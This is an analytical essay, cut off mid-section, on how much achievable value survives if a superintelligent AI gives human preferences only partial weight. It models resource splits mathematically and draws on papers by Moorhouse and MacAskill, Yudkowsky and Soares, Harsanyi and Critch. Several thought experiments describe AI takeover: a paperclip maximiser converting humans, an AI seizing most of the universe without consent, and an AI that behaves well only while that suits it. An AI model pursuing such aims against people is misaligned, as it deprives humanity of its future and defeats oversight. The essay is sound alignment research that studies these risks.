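# Partial and full value alignment: how much achievable value depends on the weight an AI gives to human preferences

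## What does it mean to give human preferences a partial weight?

Value alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) whose aims fit those of the people it affects. Much of the discussion focuses on two outcomes, one in which a very capable AI pursues what people want, and one in which it pursues something else and people lose the good future they could have had. But an AI might also give human preferences some weight, as one aim among others, and it is far from obvious how much of that good future would then survive. The question only arises for an AI, or a group of them, with enough power to decide what happens to most of the matter and energy within reach. No such system exists, so the cases that follow are thought experiments.

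Under **full alignment**, the AI aims at exactly what people would want on idealised reflection, so the resulting future depends on the conclusions they would reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate in *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. In one fully aligned future, all of these galaxies are full of people and other minds living extremely well. If people would prefer a mostly wild cosmos on reflection, the AI would leave most of it wild.

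Under **indifference**, people matter to the AI only as means or obstacles. In Nick Bostrom's standard example, retold in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips discovers how to turn sand, water, air and human beings into paperclips, and does not stop until it has converted the universe. It acts without malice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares this to people cutting down a rainforest. The animals suffer as a by-product of other plans, which is a catastrophe for them but still much better than deliberate torture.

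**Partial weight** is anything between zero and full weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on that preference. They think this is unlikely to happen, and unlikely to go well if it did. If the 20 billion galaxies hold roughly equal resources, a billionth comes to twenty galaxies. People might live there in comfort for a very long time, while the AI used everything else for its other aims.

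### An objective with two terms

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. A ranking alone doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, Bangkok could be nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses these cities to explain a solution that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The traveller considers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff rises until she finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is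 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, because the zero and the unit are free choices, as they are for temperature.

The simplest model of a partially aligned AI adds two such functions together:

U = wH + (1 − w)A

The human term H represents human preferences in the objective, and A represents all other aims. The weight w is a number from 0 to 1, and the AI brings about the feasible outcome with the highest U. At w = 0, the AI is indifferent to human preferences. It is fully aligned if w = 1 and H faithfully represents what people would want.

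We can choose the units of H and A freely, so w has no meaning until we fix their scales. Suppose an AI has w = 0.01 and we divide every number on the H scale by 100. H still expresses the same preferences, but its coefficient must grow a hundredfold to keep the AI's choices the same. When we rescale the two weights to sum to 1 again, the human term has a weight of about 0.50. The same AI can therefore be described as giving human preferences a weight of 1 per cent or 50 per cent, depending on the units.

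A sensible convention scales each term from 0, when no resources serve it, to 1, when all resources serve it as well as they can. An AI that gives H a weight of 0.01 would then give up at most about 1 per cent of the full range of A to raise H from the bottom of its range to the top.

### Scoring a future

An outcome's score on U can differ from its true human value, V, which is how good the outcome is by the human standard in use, whatever the AI's objective. We can measure V on the same kind of scale as in the holiday lottery, with extinction with no worthwhile successor at 0 (in place of Amsterdam) and the best feasible future at 1 (in place of Cardiff). A future is then worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction. This **fraction of achievable value** follows Moorhouse and MacAskill, who take "best feasible" to mean the 99.99th percentile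 of how well things could go, and who call a future mostly-great if it is worth at least 0.5. The fraction is negative for futures worse than extinction, such as those with vast and lasting suffering.

A wonderful future can have a tiny score on this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any one time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended and the Earth is a natural paradise. This future is worth more than 0.5 only if a guarantee of it is better than a coin toss between extinction and the best feasible future. Most people would presumably take the guarantee without much thought, and they are right on views that put a fairly low ceiling on how good a future can be. The common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on such views in the essay's illustrative table, but only 0.0001 on a view where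 value grows without limit in proportion to resources.

Even that looks generous on the proportional view, by which an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way and nothing else would achieve one part in 20 billion of the achievable value. The common-sense utopia stays within the solar system. Someone who holds this view should give up the guaranteed utopia for a 1-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can seem fanatical. But the utopia scores low because much more value was possible, not because the people in it are badly off.

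Other zero points suit other purposes. Marklund and colleagues want to define when an AI has done harm, so they start from *baseline value*, the value people could expect if nobody deployed the AI. A robot that knocks over a vase brings value below the baseline, but this is hardly a catastrophe. To measure how severe a fall is, they add *orthogonal value*, the expected value, judged by human preferences, of a very simple course of events that carries no information about those preferences, such as the world being shuffled at random. The further an AI moves the world from the baseline towards the orthogonal value, the worse the catastrophe. The two ways of scoring can give different results. An AI that secured 0.0001 of achievable value would have wasted nearly all of it, but might still have beaten the baseline if people would have done worse on their own.

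### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

"Partly aligned" can mean the weight w in the objective, the **resource share** s (the fraction of all usable matter and energy that the AI devotes to the human term), the fraction of achievable value that is realized, or how often a system behaves well today. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which usually makes the situation look better than it is.

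The share of resources people receive depends on more than the weight. If H and A both grow in proportion to resources and compete for the same ones, an AI with w = 0.3 gives people nothing, since each unit adds more to U when it goes to A. If the AI's other aims stop benefiting from more resources after a very small amount, an AI with w = 0.001 may give people nearly everything. How much value people get from a given share of resources also depends on what they value. The twenty galaxies in the example above are a billionth of the resources. They can yield about a billionth of achievable value for somebody whose values are proportional to resources, but almost all of it for somebody whose values come close to their maximum with a few planets.

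The worst confusion involves present behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against inferring that an AI is "95 percent nice" because it acts nice 95 per cent of the time, and that it will therefore one day leave humanity a respectable portion of the universe. They are right to reject this inference, but the reasons differ for each of the three other numbers.

An AI's behaviour reveals the weight w only where acting on H would differ from acting on A, which may seldom happen in ordinary work such as fixing code or answering questions. An AI with w = 0 can behave well because good behaviour is useful to it for the time being, or because its odd aims happen to coincide with helpfulness in the settings where its developers trained it. An AI with w = 1 could still fail one time in twenty through incompetence.

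A success rate counts every episode equally, even though some episodes affect far more resources than others. A single decision about who controls the industrial base could determine where almost all resources go, and that decision could be among the 5 per cent that fail.

A powerful optimiser pursues the outcome it ranks highest, so the result depends on which outcome that is, not on how well its ranking matches the human one on average. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An agent controls two railway switches with two trains approaching, which makes four possible settings. People value them at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns) and 0.0 (both turn and crash). The agent gives the first three settings the same values as people do but values the crash at 1.0, so it crashes the trains. With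 ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and an agent that agreed with people about 1,023 of them could still rank the worst one highest.

This proves that such value functions exist, but Cross and colleagues note that it does not show how likely training is to produce one. In a related model, they expect the most natural candidates for a close match to be well aligned. Good behaviour today is therefore some evidence about what an AI is aiming at, but it is not a measurement of w, s or V.

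### What people would want, and what the machine contains

Full alignment measures V by what people would want on idealised reflection. The best-known account of such reflection is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the goal for a superintelligent AI. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it holds one, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

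Extrapolation extends this to "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be, and had developed further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

"Coherent" refers to agreement between people. The AI is to act where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then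 prevent people from being turned into paperclips without intervening in their choice of toppings.

This defines a target but doesn't give a way to compute it. Yudkowsky writes that the AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain and does "something complicated". It is also unclear whether the procedure has a single answer. Preferences may also be the wrong foundation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accounts of alignment should not treat them as basic, partly because preferences change, some are antisocial, and behaviour is a poor guide to them. Extrapolation answers some of these objections, since it removes Fred's hatred, but not all of them. Someone who prefers another standard, such as what is morally best, can substitute it for V and ask the same question about partial weight.

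Whatever the standard, V measures the outcome, while H is what the machine actually contains. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a person whose utility depends on many attributes of the world and a robot whose objective depends on only some of them, because listing them all is intractable. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction when they separate an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first AI has a small w, while the second may have a large w but the wrong H.

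### The question in exact form

An AI that gives human preferences partial weight chooses the feasible outcome that maximises U = wH + (1 − w)A, where w is between 0 and 1. What is V at that outcome, on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future?

The answer depends first on the shape of V, meaning whether human value keeps growing in proportion to resources or nearly reaches its maximum with a small share of them. It depends equally on the shape of A, because the AI's other aims may need only limited resources and leave the rest of the universe free, or may compete for all of it. It also depends on how the AI combines H and A. The AI might add them, multiply them so that the total is zero if either is zero, or turn to human preferences only after it has satisfied everything else. Finally, it depends on whether H is complete. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has every human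 value except the taste for novelty and repeats the same best day for people forever.

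## How does a weight become a share of resources and of value?

Suppose the AI's version of human preferences is complete and accurate, so that H = V, and the AI only has to divide a fixed stock of resources. It gives a share s to what people value and the remaining 1 − s to its other aims. No resource serves both, which makes this a harder case for people than one where the aims overlap. The AI chooses s to maximise

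U(s) = wV(s) + (1 − w)A(1 − s)

where each term is 0 with no resources and 1 with the whole stock.

In this model, the AI compares how much the next small amount of resources would add to U on either side. If it goes to people, U rises by w times the slope of V. If it goes to the other aims, U rises by 1 − w times the slope of A. The AI moves resources towards the larger gain until the two gains are equal or one side has everything. The split therefore depends on the slopes as well as the weight, and the slopes can differ by factors of a billion.

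### Two linear terms

If both values are linear, then V(s) = s and A(1 − s) = 1 − s, and the objective simplifies:

U(s) = ws + (1 − w)(1 − s) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)s

At w = 0.05, U = 0.95 − 0.9s, which falls as people's share of the universe, s, rises. U is therefore highest at s = 0, where people get none of the achievable value. They also get nothing at w = 0.49, where U = 0.51 − 0.02s. At w = 0.51 they get everything, and at exactly w = 0.5 the AI is indifferent between all splits.

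An AI that gives human preferences a 5 per cent weight won't necessarily spend 5 per cent of its resources on them. Suppose a shopper gets 95p worth of enjoyment from every apple and 5p worth from every pear, however many she already has. If apples and pears cost the same, she fills her whole basket with apples, even though she likes pears, because the next apple is always worth more to her than the next pear.

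### Diminishing returns

The shopper would buy some pears if she tired of apples. A standard model of this makes the value of the next unit proportional to x^(−γ), where x is the amount a side already has and γ measures curvature. At γ = 0, total value is linear in resources. At γ = 1, doubling the resources on one side halves the value of the next unit there, and at γ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter.

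If V and A have the same curvature, the gains on the two sides are equal when

w × s^(−γ) = (1 − w) × (1 − s)^(−γ)

and rearranging gives

s/(1 − s) = (w/(1 − w))^(1/γ)

A weight of 0.05 corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and raising these odds to the power 1/γ gives the split of resources. With γ = 0.5, the odds become 1 to 361 and people get about 0.3 per cent of resources. With γ = 1, the odds stay the same and people get 5 per cent. With γ = 2, the odds become about 0.23 to 1 and people get about 19 per cent. The intuition that a weight works like a share of a budget is therefore right only when the curvature γ is 1, where value grows with the logarithm of resources.

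The share of value also differs from the share of resources. With γ = 0.5, V is the square root of s, so 0.3 per cent of resources yields about 5 per cent of achievable value. With γ = 1 or more, the formula puts the value of having no resources at minus infinity, so value can't be measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights here therefore assume a different convention, under which the next unit is worth the same to both terms when each has half the stock. Someone with such values would also refuse any gamble with any chance of extinction, however good the prize. Few people's values are like that when resources are close to zero, so the logarithm and the steeper curve describe the middle of the range better than the bottom.

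### Satiable human value

Human value might instead come close to its maximum with a tiny share of the universe. A simple curve with this property is

V(s) = 1 − exp(−s/k)

where k is a small number that sets how much is enough. People reach 63 per cent of the achievable value with a share of k, 95 per cent with 3k and 99.9 per cent with about 7k. If k is a billionth, it comes to twenty galaxies.

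Now let the AI's other aims be linear. The slope of V is exp(−s/k)/k and the slope of A is 1, so the gains are equal when

(w/k) × exp(−s/k) = 1 − w

Solving for s, and putting the answer back into V, gives

s = k ln(w/((1 − w)k))

V = 1 − k(1 − w)/w

With k = 10^-9 and w = 10^-6, the expression inside the logarithm is about 1,000, and its logarithm is 6.9. People get about 7 billionths of all resources, or 138 galaxies, and 99.9 per cent of the achievable value. Such a small weight is enough because the AI gives up almost nothing.

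These formulas apply only if the first unit adds more to U when given to people than when kept for the other aims. At s = 0, a unit given to people adds w/k to U, and a unit kept for the other aims adds 1 − w. If w/(1 − w) is below k, the AI gives people nothing. The **threshold weight** is therefore about k when k is small. The table shows the results on either side of this threshold for k = 10^-9.

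| Weight on human preferences | Share of resources | Fraction of achievable value |
|---|---|---|
| half a billionth | 0 | 0 |
| 1 billionth (the threshold) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 billionths | 0.7 billionths | 50% |
| 10 billionths | 2.3 billionths | 90% |
| 1 millionth | 6.9 billionths | 99.9% |
| 5 per cent | 17.8 billionths | 99.999998% |

Nearly all the change happens within a factor of ten of the threshold. Twice the threshold weight is already enough to secure a mostly-great future. Raising the weight from a billionth to ten billionths increases people's share from nothing to 90 per cent, while raising it from a millionth to 5 per cent adds only a tenth of one per cent.

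The threshold doesn't depend much on the exact curve. Suppose people need a share m to live well, and get no value from less and no extra value from more. Giving them that share adds w to U and subtracts (1 − w)m, so the AI does it if w/(1 − w) is greater than m. With either curve, the weight has to exceed roughly the share of the universe that people need.

### Satiable other aims

The same algebra works with the roles reversed. Let V be linear and let A approach its maximum with a few billionths of the universe. The other aims then receive

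1 − s = k ln((1 − w)/(wk))

With the same k and w, the logarithm is now ln(10^15), or about 34.5. The AI keeps about 35 billionths of the universe, or some 690 galaxies. People get the rest, and all but 35 billionths of the achievable value. Cutting the weight another millionfold, to 10^-12, raises the AI's share only to 48 billionths. A small enough weight would still secure nothing, but writing it out would take a decimal point followed by more than 400 million zeros.

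This looks like the most favourable case for a partially aligned AI, since even a person whose values are proportional to resources ends up with nearly everything. But it requires all of the AI's other aims to be satiable. Suppose a thousandth of A is linear, so that A = 0.999 × (satiable part) + 0.001 × (share of resources). Once the satiable part is nearly full, a further unit given to A still adds 0.001 × (1 − w) to U, while a unit given to people adds w. At w = 10^-6, the unit given to A adds about a thousand times as much, so every remaining unit goes to A and people with linear values get nothing. An AI with 999 satiable aims and one linear aim therefore allocates most of the resources as if it had only the linear one.

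If both terms are satiable, the gains are equal at

s = 1/2 − (k/2) ln((1 − w)/w)

For k = 10^-9 and w = 10^-6, the human share is half the universe, less about 7 billionths. Each side has hundreds of millions of times what it needs, so both terms are almost at their maximum and the weight hardly matters. This result depends on needs being small compared with the available resources. If k is 0.3 for both terms, so that each side needs most of the universe to be nearly satisfied, a weight of 0.05 secures only about 6 per cent of resources and 18 per cent of value.

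The next table shows the four combinations for a weight of one in a million, with k equal to one billionth wherever a term is satiable.

| | Other aims linear | Other aims satiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Human value linear** | People get no resources and no value | People get all but 35 billionths of resources and of value |
| **Human value satiable** | People get 7 billionths of resources and 99.9% of value | People get about half of resources and practically all value |

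In three of the cells, a weight of one in a million secures at least 99.9 per cent of what people could have had, but in the fourth, even a weight of 49 per cent would secure nothing. Which cell we would be in therefore usually matters far more than whether an AI gives human preferences a weight of 1 per cent or 10 per cent. That depends on whether human value is satiable and whether the AI has even one insatiable aim.

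### What the weight is a weight of

These results depend on both terms running from 0 to 1. On other scales, the same weight has a different effect. Suppose a developer gives human preferences a weight of 0.05 but mistakenly scores the other aims from 0 to 100. The objective is then 0.05V + 0.95 × 100 × A. When the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the weight on V is 0.05/95.05, or about 0.05 per cent.

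How much damage this does depends on the shapes. Multiplying A by 100 divides the odds w/(1 − w) by 100. The human share of resources then falls roughly ten-thousandfold if γ = 0.5, a hundredfold if γ = 1, and only from 19 to 2 per cent if γ = 2. If human value is satiable with k at a billionth and the other aims are linear, people lose about two millionths of the achievable value, which is too little to notice.

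One of several ways to put two utility functions on a common scale is to run each from 0 to 1. This is called **range normalisation** because it gives every function the same distance between its best and worst outcomes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue against it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weight each theory by her confidence in it, but the same mathematics applies to terms in an AI's objective.

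In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 per cent to an absolutist theory that sorts acts into the permitted and the forbidden. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The absolutist theory puts a lie at the bottom of its scale. Range normalisation makes the distance from top to bottom the same for both theories, so the lie counts as heavily as a catastrophe for billions of people. The absolutist theory therefore determines the choice, and would do so even if Sophie gave it only a millionth of one per cent. Range normalisation depends only on the two extremes of each scale, not on where the other options fall.

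Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer **variance normalisation**, which rescales every function to have the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread around their average. One of their arguments measures a function's influence by its distance from a function that scores all options equally and so has no influence on any choice. For example, if one function scores two options −4 and 1 and another scores them 3 and 4, the gaps are 5 and 1, so the first has five times the influence before rescaling. For any number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so functions with equal variance have equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that this argument relies on ordinary straight-line distance, and that another notion of distance leads to range normalisation instead. Their second argument, based on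 how much each theory would gain from a slightly larger vote, also favours variance normalisation.

Variance depends on how much each option counts, and this choice matters a great deal for a satiable V. If every share from 0 to 1 counts equally, a linear A has a standard deviation of about 0.29. A satiable V with k at a billionth is almost exactly 1 over nearly the whole range, so its standard deviation is only about 0.00002. Variance normalisation then multiplies V by about 13,000 relative to A. A weight of one in a million on this scale is equivalent to over 1 per cent on the 0-to-1 scale, and the threshold weight falls from a billionth to less than a ten-trillionth. But if half of the options give people nothing and the other half give them everything, both terms have the same spread, and variance normalisation gives the same relative weights as the 0-to-1 scale.

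Normalisation doesn't change what a given AI does, but it matters to anyone choosing the weights, such as a developer or a group negotiating over a shared system, because a promise of "5 per cent for human preferences" is worth very different amounts under different conventions. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay about the same research, adds that parties can gain by lying under any normalisation, unless it lets one party dictate the result. With range normalisation, for instance, a party could hide how bad its worst outcome would be, which stretches its other preferences over more of the scale.

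A weight measured against the whole of what is feasible can change when the feasible set grows. Take an AI that can reach only the Milky Way and maximises 0.05V + 0.95a, where a is the number of galaxies devoted to its other aims. Let human value be satiable, with k at a thousandth of a galaxy. The AI gives people about 0.004 of a galaxy, which provides 98 per cent of the achievable value. Then it learns how to reach 20 billion galaxies. Its preferences haven't changed, and people still get the same 0.004 of a galaxy and 98 per cent of the value. But a now runs up to 20 billion, so if we rescale it to end at 1, the weight on human preferences drops from 5 per cent to less than three trillionths. An AI with a minute weight on human preferences can therefore treat people exactly as well as one with a much larger weight. The rate at which the AI trades human value against its other aims is a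 more stable description.

### Products and minimums

All the splits so far come from an AI that adds its terms. It could multiply them instead and maximise V^w × A^(1 − w). The same s maximises the logarithm of this product, which is w ln V + (1 − w) ln A. With both terms linear, the gains are equal when

w/s = (1 − w)/(1 − s)

so s = w. A weight of 0.05 now gives people 5 per cent of resources and 5 per cent of value, where the sum gave them nothing. Multiplying A by 100 makes no difference either, since it multiplies the product by the same constant for every s.

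When human value is satiable and the other aims are linear, the product and the sum give nearly the same result at high weights. At w = 10^-6 and k = 10^-9, both give people 99.9 per cent of the achievable value. They differ near the threshold, because the product has no threshold. If x is the ratio of w/(1 − w) to k, the product gives people about x/(1 + x) of the achievable value. This is a half at the threshold weight, where the sum gives zero, and a third at half the threshold weight.

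A product of this kind is best known from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which two parties settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from what that party would get without an agreement. An AI that divided the universe as a bargain with people would leave them a share equal to their bargaining weight if neither side could secure anything without an agreement. But suppose the AI could secure 90 per cent of the universe without anybody's consent, and people could secure nothing. Only the remaining 10 per cent is then negotiable, so s = 0.1w, and a weight of 0.05 gives people half a per cent. An AI powerful enough to decide the future by itself could secure close to 100 per cent, which leaves almost nothing to bargain over. For people to get a share equal to their weight, the AI's objective would have to be a product that measures both sides' gains from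 zero, and bargaining gives no reason to expect such an objective.

An AI could also maximise the minimum of V and A. It would then raise whichever is lower, and if both are linear it would split the universe in half. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, look for a compromise between this rule and a plain sum, so that an AI favours the objective that is doing worst without ignoring the others. One of their functions replaces each score x with 1 − exp(−cx) before adding, so further gains count for less when an objective is already doing well. The constant c sets how strongly the rule favours the worst-off objective.

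This is the same curve as the satiable V above, with c in place of 1/k, so a soft minimum of two linear terms leads to the same split as a sum of two satiable ones. With weights of 0.05 and 0.95, people get 1 per cent of resources at c = 3, 35 per cent at c = 10 and 49 per cent at c = 100. One can't tell from the split alone whether an AI has linear aims and a soft-minimum rule or satiable aims that it adds up. The difference matters for people, though, because if human value is linear, 35 per cent of the resources is worth 35 per cent of the achievable value, even if the AI's objective counts them as nearly satisfied.

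A change of scale also moves the human share of resources in different directions under different rules. The table gives this share for two linear terms, with w = 0.05 for every rule except the plain minimum, which has no weights.

| Rule | A runs from 0 to 1 | A multiplied by 100 | A divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Weighted product | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Soft minimum (c = 10) | 35% | 98% | 17% |
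| Minimum | 50% | 99% | 1% |

If an AI maximizes the sum of its aims' scores, inflating the scores of aims other than human preferences can only hurt people, because resources given to those aims look more productive. If it maximizes the lowest score instead, the inflation helps people, because the other aims already look well provided for. A developer who corrects a scaling error without knowing how the system combines the scores could therefore make people worse off.

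A strict order of priority makes the weight irrelevant. If the AI turns to human preferences only after it has done everything it can for its other aims, people get nothing as long as those aims can gain anything from more resources. People would get nothing even with the satiable A above, since it never quite reaches 1. They would get the remainder only if the other aims had a hard limit, such as making exactly a million paperclips. Smith and colleagues also describe threshold rules, under which a system raises one objective to a set level before turning to the rest. If that level were 0.3 for a linear V, people would get 30 per cent of the universe.

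### Is there a reason to add?

Because so much depends on the rule, it would help to know which one an advanced AI would follow. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 about how to combine the interests of people in a society, and it seems to favour the weighted sum. The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that each person's ranking of uncertain prospects, and the overall ranking, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the same theory used to assign numbers to the holiday destinations. The second, called *ex ante* Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the overall ranking ranks prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

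Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example about fruit to show why overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least, so a coconut for each counts as 0. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether both get their favourite fruit or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets their favourite while the other gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of their favourite or a coconut in both lotteries, so the lotteries must be equally good overall. By expected utility theory, half the value of pleasing both then equals half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. The value of pleasing both is therefore the sum of the separate values. Each separate value is that person's utility multiplied by a constant, which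 is the weight.

For an AI, the two "individuals" are the human term and the other aims. The Pareto condition then requires the AI to prefer any prospect that is better by both terms, and an AI with no further aims would have little reason to reject this. Maximizing a product of the terms can violate the condition. Suppose an AI with equal weights can divide the universe in half, but doing so wastes a tenth of the resources, so that V and A are both 0.45. Or it can toss a coin and give everything to the winning side. The coin toss is better by both terms, because it gives each an expected value of 0.5. But the product is 0 however the coin lands, because one term is always 0, so the AI chooses the wasteful division. It could avoid this by multiplying the two expected values instead of the final ones. It would then value the coin toss at 0.5 but each of its two results at 0, so after seeing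 how the coin landed it would want to toss again.

Many people would still prefer the safe division to a coin toss for the universe. That isn't a reason to use the product, because V itself should include any reluctance to gamble. Somebody who prefers a certain 45 per cent of the universe to an even chance of all of it doesn't have linear values. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay that applies the theorem to AI, makes the same point about equality between people. It argues that individual utilities already account for aversion to risk, and that a designer who adds a separate term for equality may build an AI that makes choices everyone rejects.

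Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, however. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, because the unit of each utility scale is arbitrary, one can choose scales with the weights built in and write the result as a plain sum. A weight of a trillionth on human preferences satisfies Harsanyi's conditions as well as a weight of a half does. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts a similar criticism on Harsanyi's behalf, that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism and not the ordinary form in which everyone counts equally.

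Scholars also disagree about what the theorem adds up. Economists first acclaimed Harsanyi's results as pathbreaking, but Amartya Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). Sen objected that a utility inferred from lotteries needn't measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a utility that is the square root of well-being. The sum of such utilities is higher when two people have five units of well-being each than when one has ten and the other has none, although total well-being is the same. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is mostly about words. The calculations of shares don't depend on who is right, because V is defined by gambles between futures, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill. Sen's objection does matter if V is taken to mean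 the total well-being in a future.

The premises of Harsanyi's theorem can also fail. Some philosophers accept the Pareto condition when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are uncertain, and others reject the axiom of expected utility theory that the repeated coin-tosser violates. A trained AI might violate both simply because nothing in its training made its choices satisfy them. The theorem is a good argument that a coherent AI with two aims would behave as if it were adding them, but it doesn't guarantee that a real AI would be coherent. If a real AI were coherent, adding the two aims would leave people with nothing when both terms are linear and theirs has the smaller weight.

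### Weights that move

Harsanyi's two parties also agree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what happens if they don't. He imagines two parties, such as countries or members of a household, that build a machine to act for both. They want a *Pareto optimal* policy, one that can't be improved for either party without making the other worse off.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10 per cent chance that it will look green. Bob reverses these probabilities. A robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights will split the cake if each weight is between one third and two thirds, which gives them 20 each. Outside that range, it gives the whole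 cake to the person with the larger weight, whatever the colour. But the robot could instead give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each is 90 per cent sure of getting the cake, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this to sharing. Critch shows that no fixed weights can match this arrangement for both of them, even if the robot can use the colour to break ties.

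The optimal robot changes the weights as it learns. It multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of her weight to his becomes 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or nine to one. Alice's weight is now 0.9, which is above two thirds, so she gets the cake. The party that predicts better gains influence over the robot's goals as well as its forecasts, because both parties would have accepted that bet in advance. When the parties have the same beliefs, the ratio stays constant, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case of Critch's result.

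An AI that judges both terms by a single set of beliefs is in Harsanyi's position, and its w stays fixed. If the weight is a settlement between parties who disagree about the world, it changes as the AI observes events. Suppose people start with a weight of 0.05, and the robot observes an event that they had given a 90 per cent probability and the other party 10 per cent. Their odds rise from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19, which is a weight of 0.32. A second such observation raises it to 0.81. If both terms are linear, people then go from getting nothing to getting everything.

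The drift could just as easily go the other way, and small differences compound. If the other party assigns a probability of 60 per cent to each of fifty events that then happen, and people assign 50 per cent, the ratio of the human weight to the other party's shrinks by a factor of about 9,000, and a human weight of 5 per cent falls to about six millionths. People whose values are proportional to resources would then lose almost everything if the other party's values are only slightly curved, but people who could be content with a billionth of the universe would hardly be affected.

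Critch also points out that Pareto optimality is a weak standard, since a machine that serves one party and completely ignores the other meets it. A weighted sum also can't pick out a particular compromise when the possible outcomes lie on a straight line, as they do with two linear terms. If the weights are equal, every split scores the same; otherwise, the party with the larger weight gets everything. He suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the line becomes a curve, which would let the parties aim for the split they had agreed on.

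His result about changing weights assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. People who saw another party predict better fifty times in a row would have good reason to adopt its forecasts before making an agreement. Both parties would then make the same predictions, and the weight would stop changing.

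## Does human value keep growing with resources?

When an AI's other aims are linear in resources, a tiny weight on human preferences secures nearly everything people could have had if human value is satiable, and nothing if human value is linear too. The third part of Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* is the fullest attempt to settle which it is. The paper is about whether humanity, if it survives, would reach a mostly-great future without anybody aiming at one, not about the weights in an AI's objective.

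They call a moral view **easygoing** if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best feasible one, and **fussy** if it counts only a narrow range. More precisely, a view is fussy if it puts the chance of a mostly-great future at, say, less than 1 per cent, assuming people survive but try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. They argue that almost every plausible view is fussy.

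A fussy view needn't be linear in resources, though. On some fussy views, a few galaxies might be enough, but only if they were used in a very particular way. An AI with an accurate human term would use whatever resources it gave people in that way, so this kind of fussiness wouldn't reduce the value people get. A partially aligned AI may still give people too few resources.

### If value is proportional to resources

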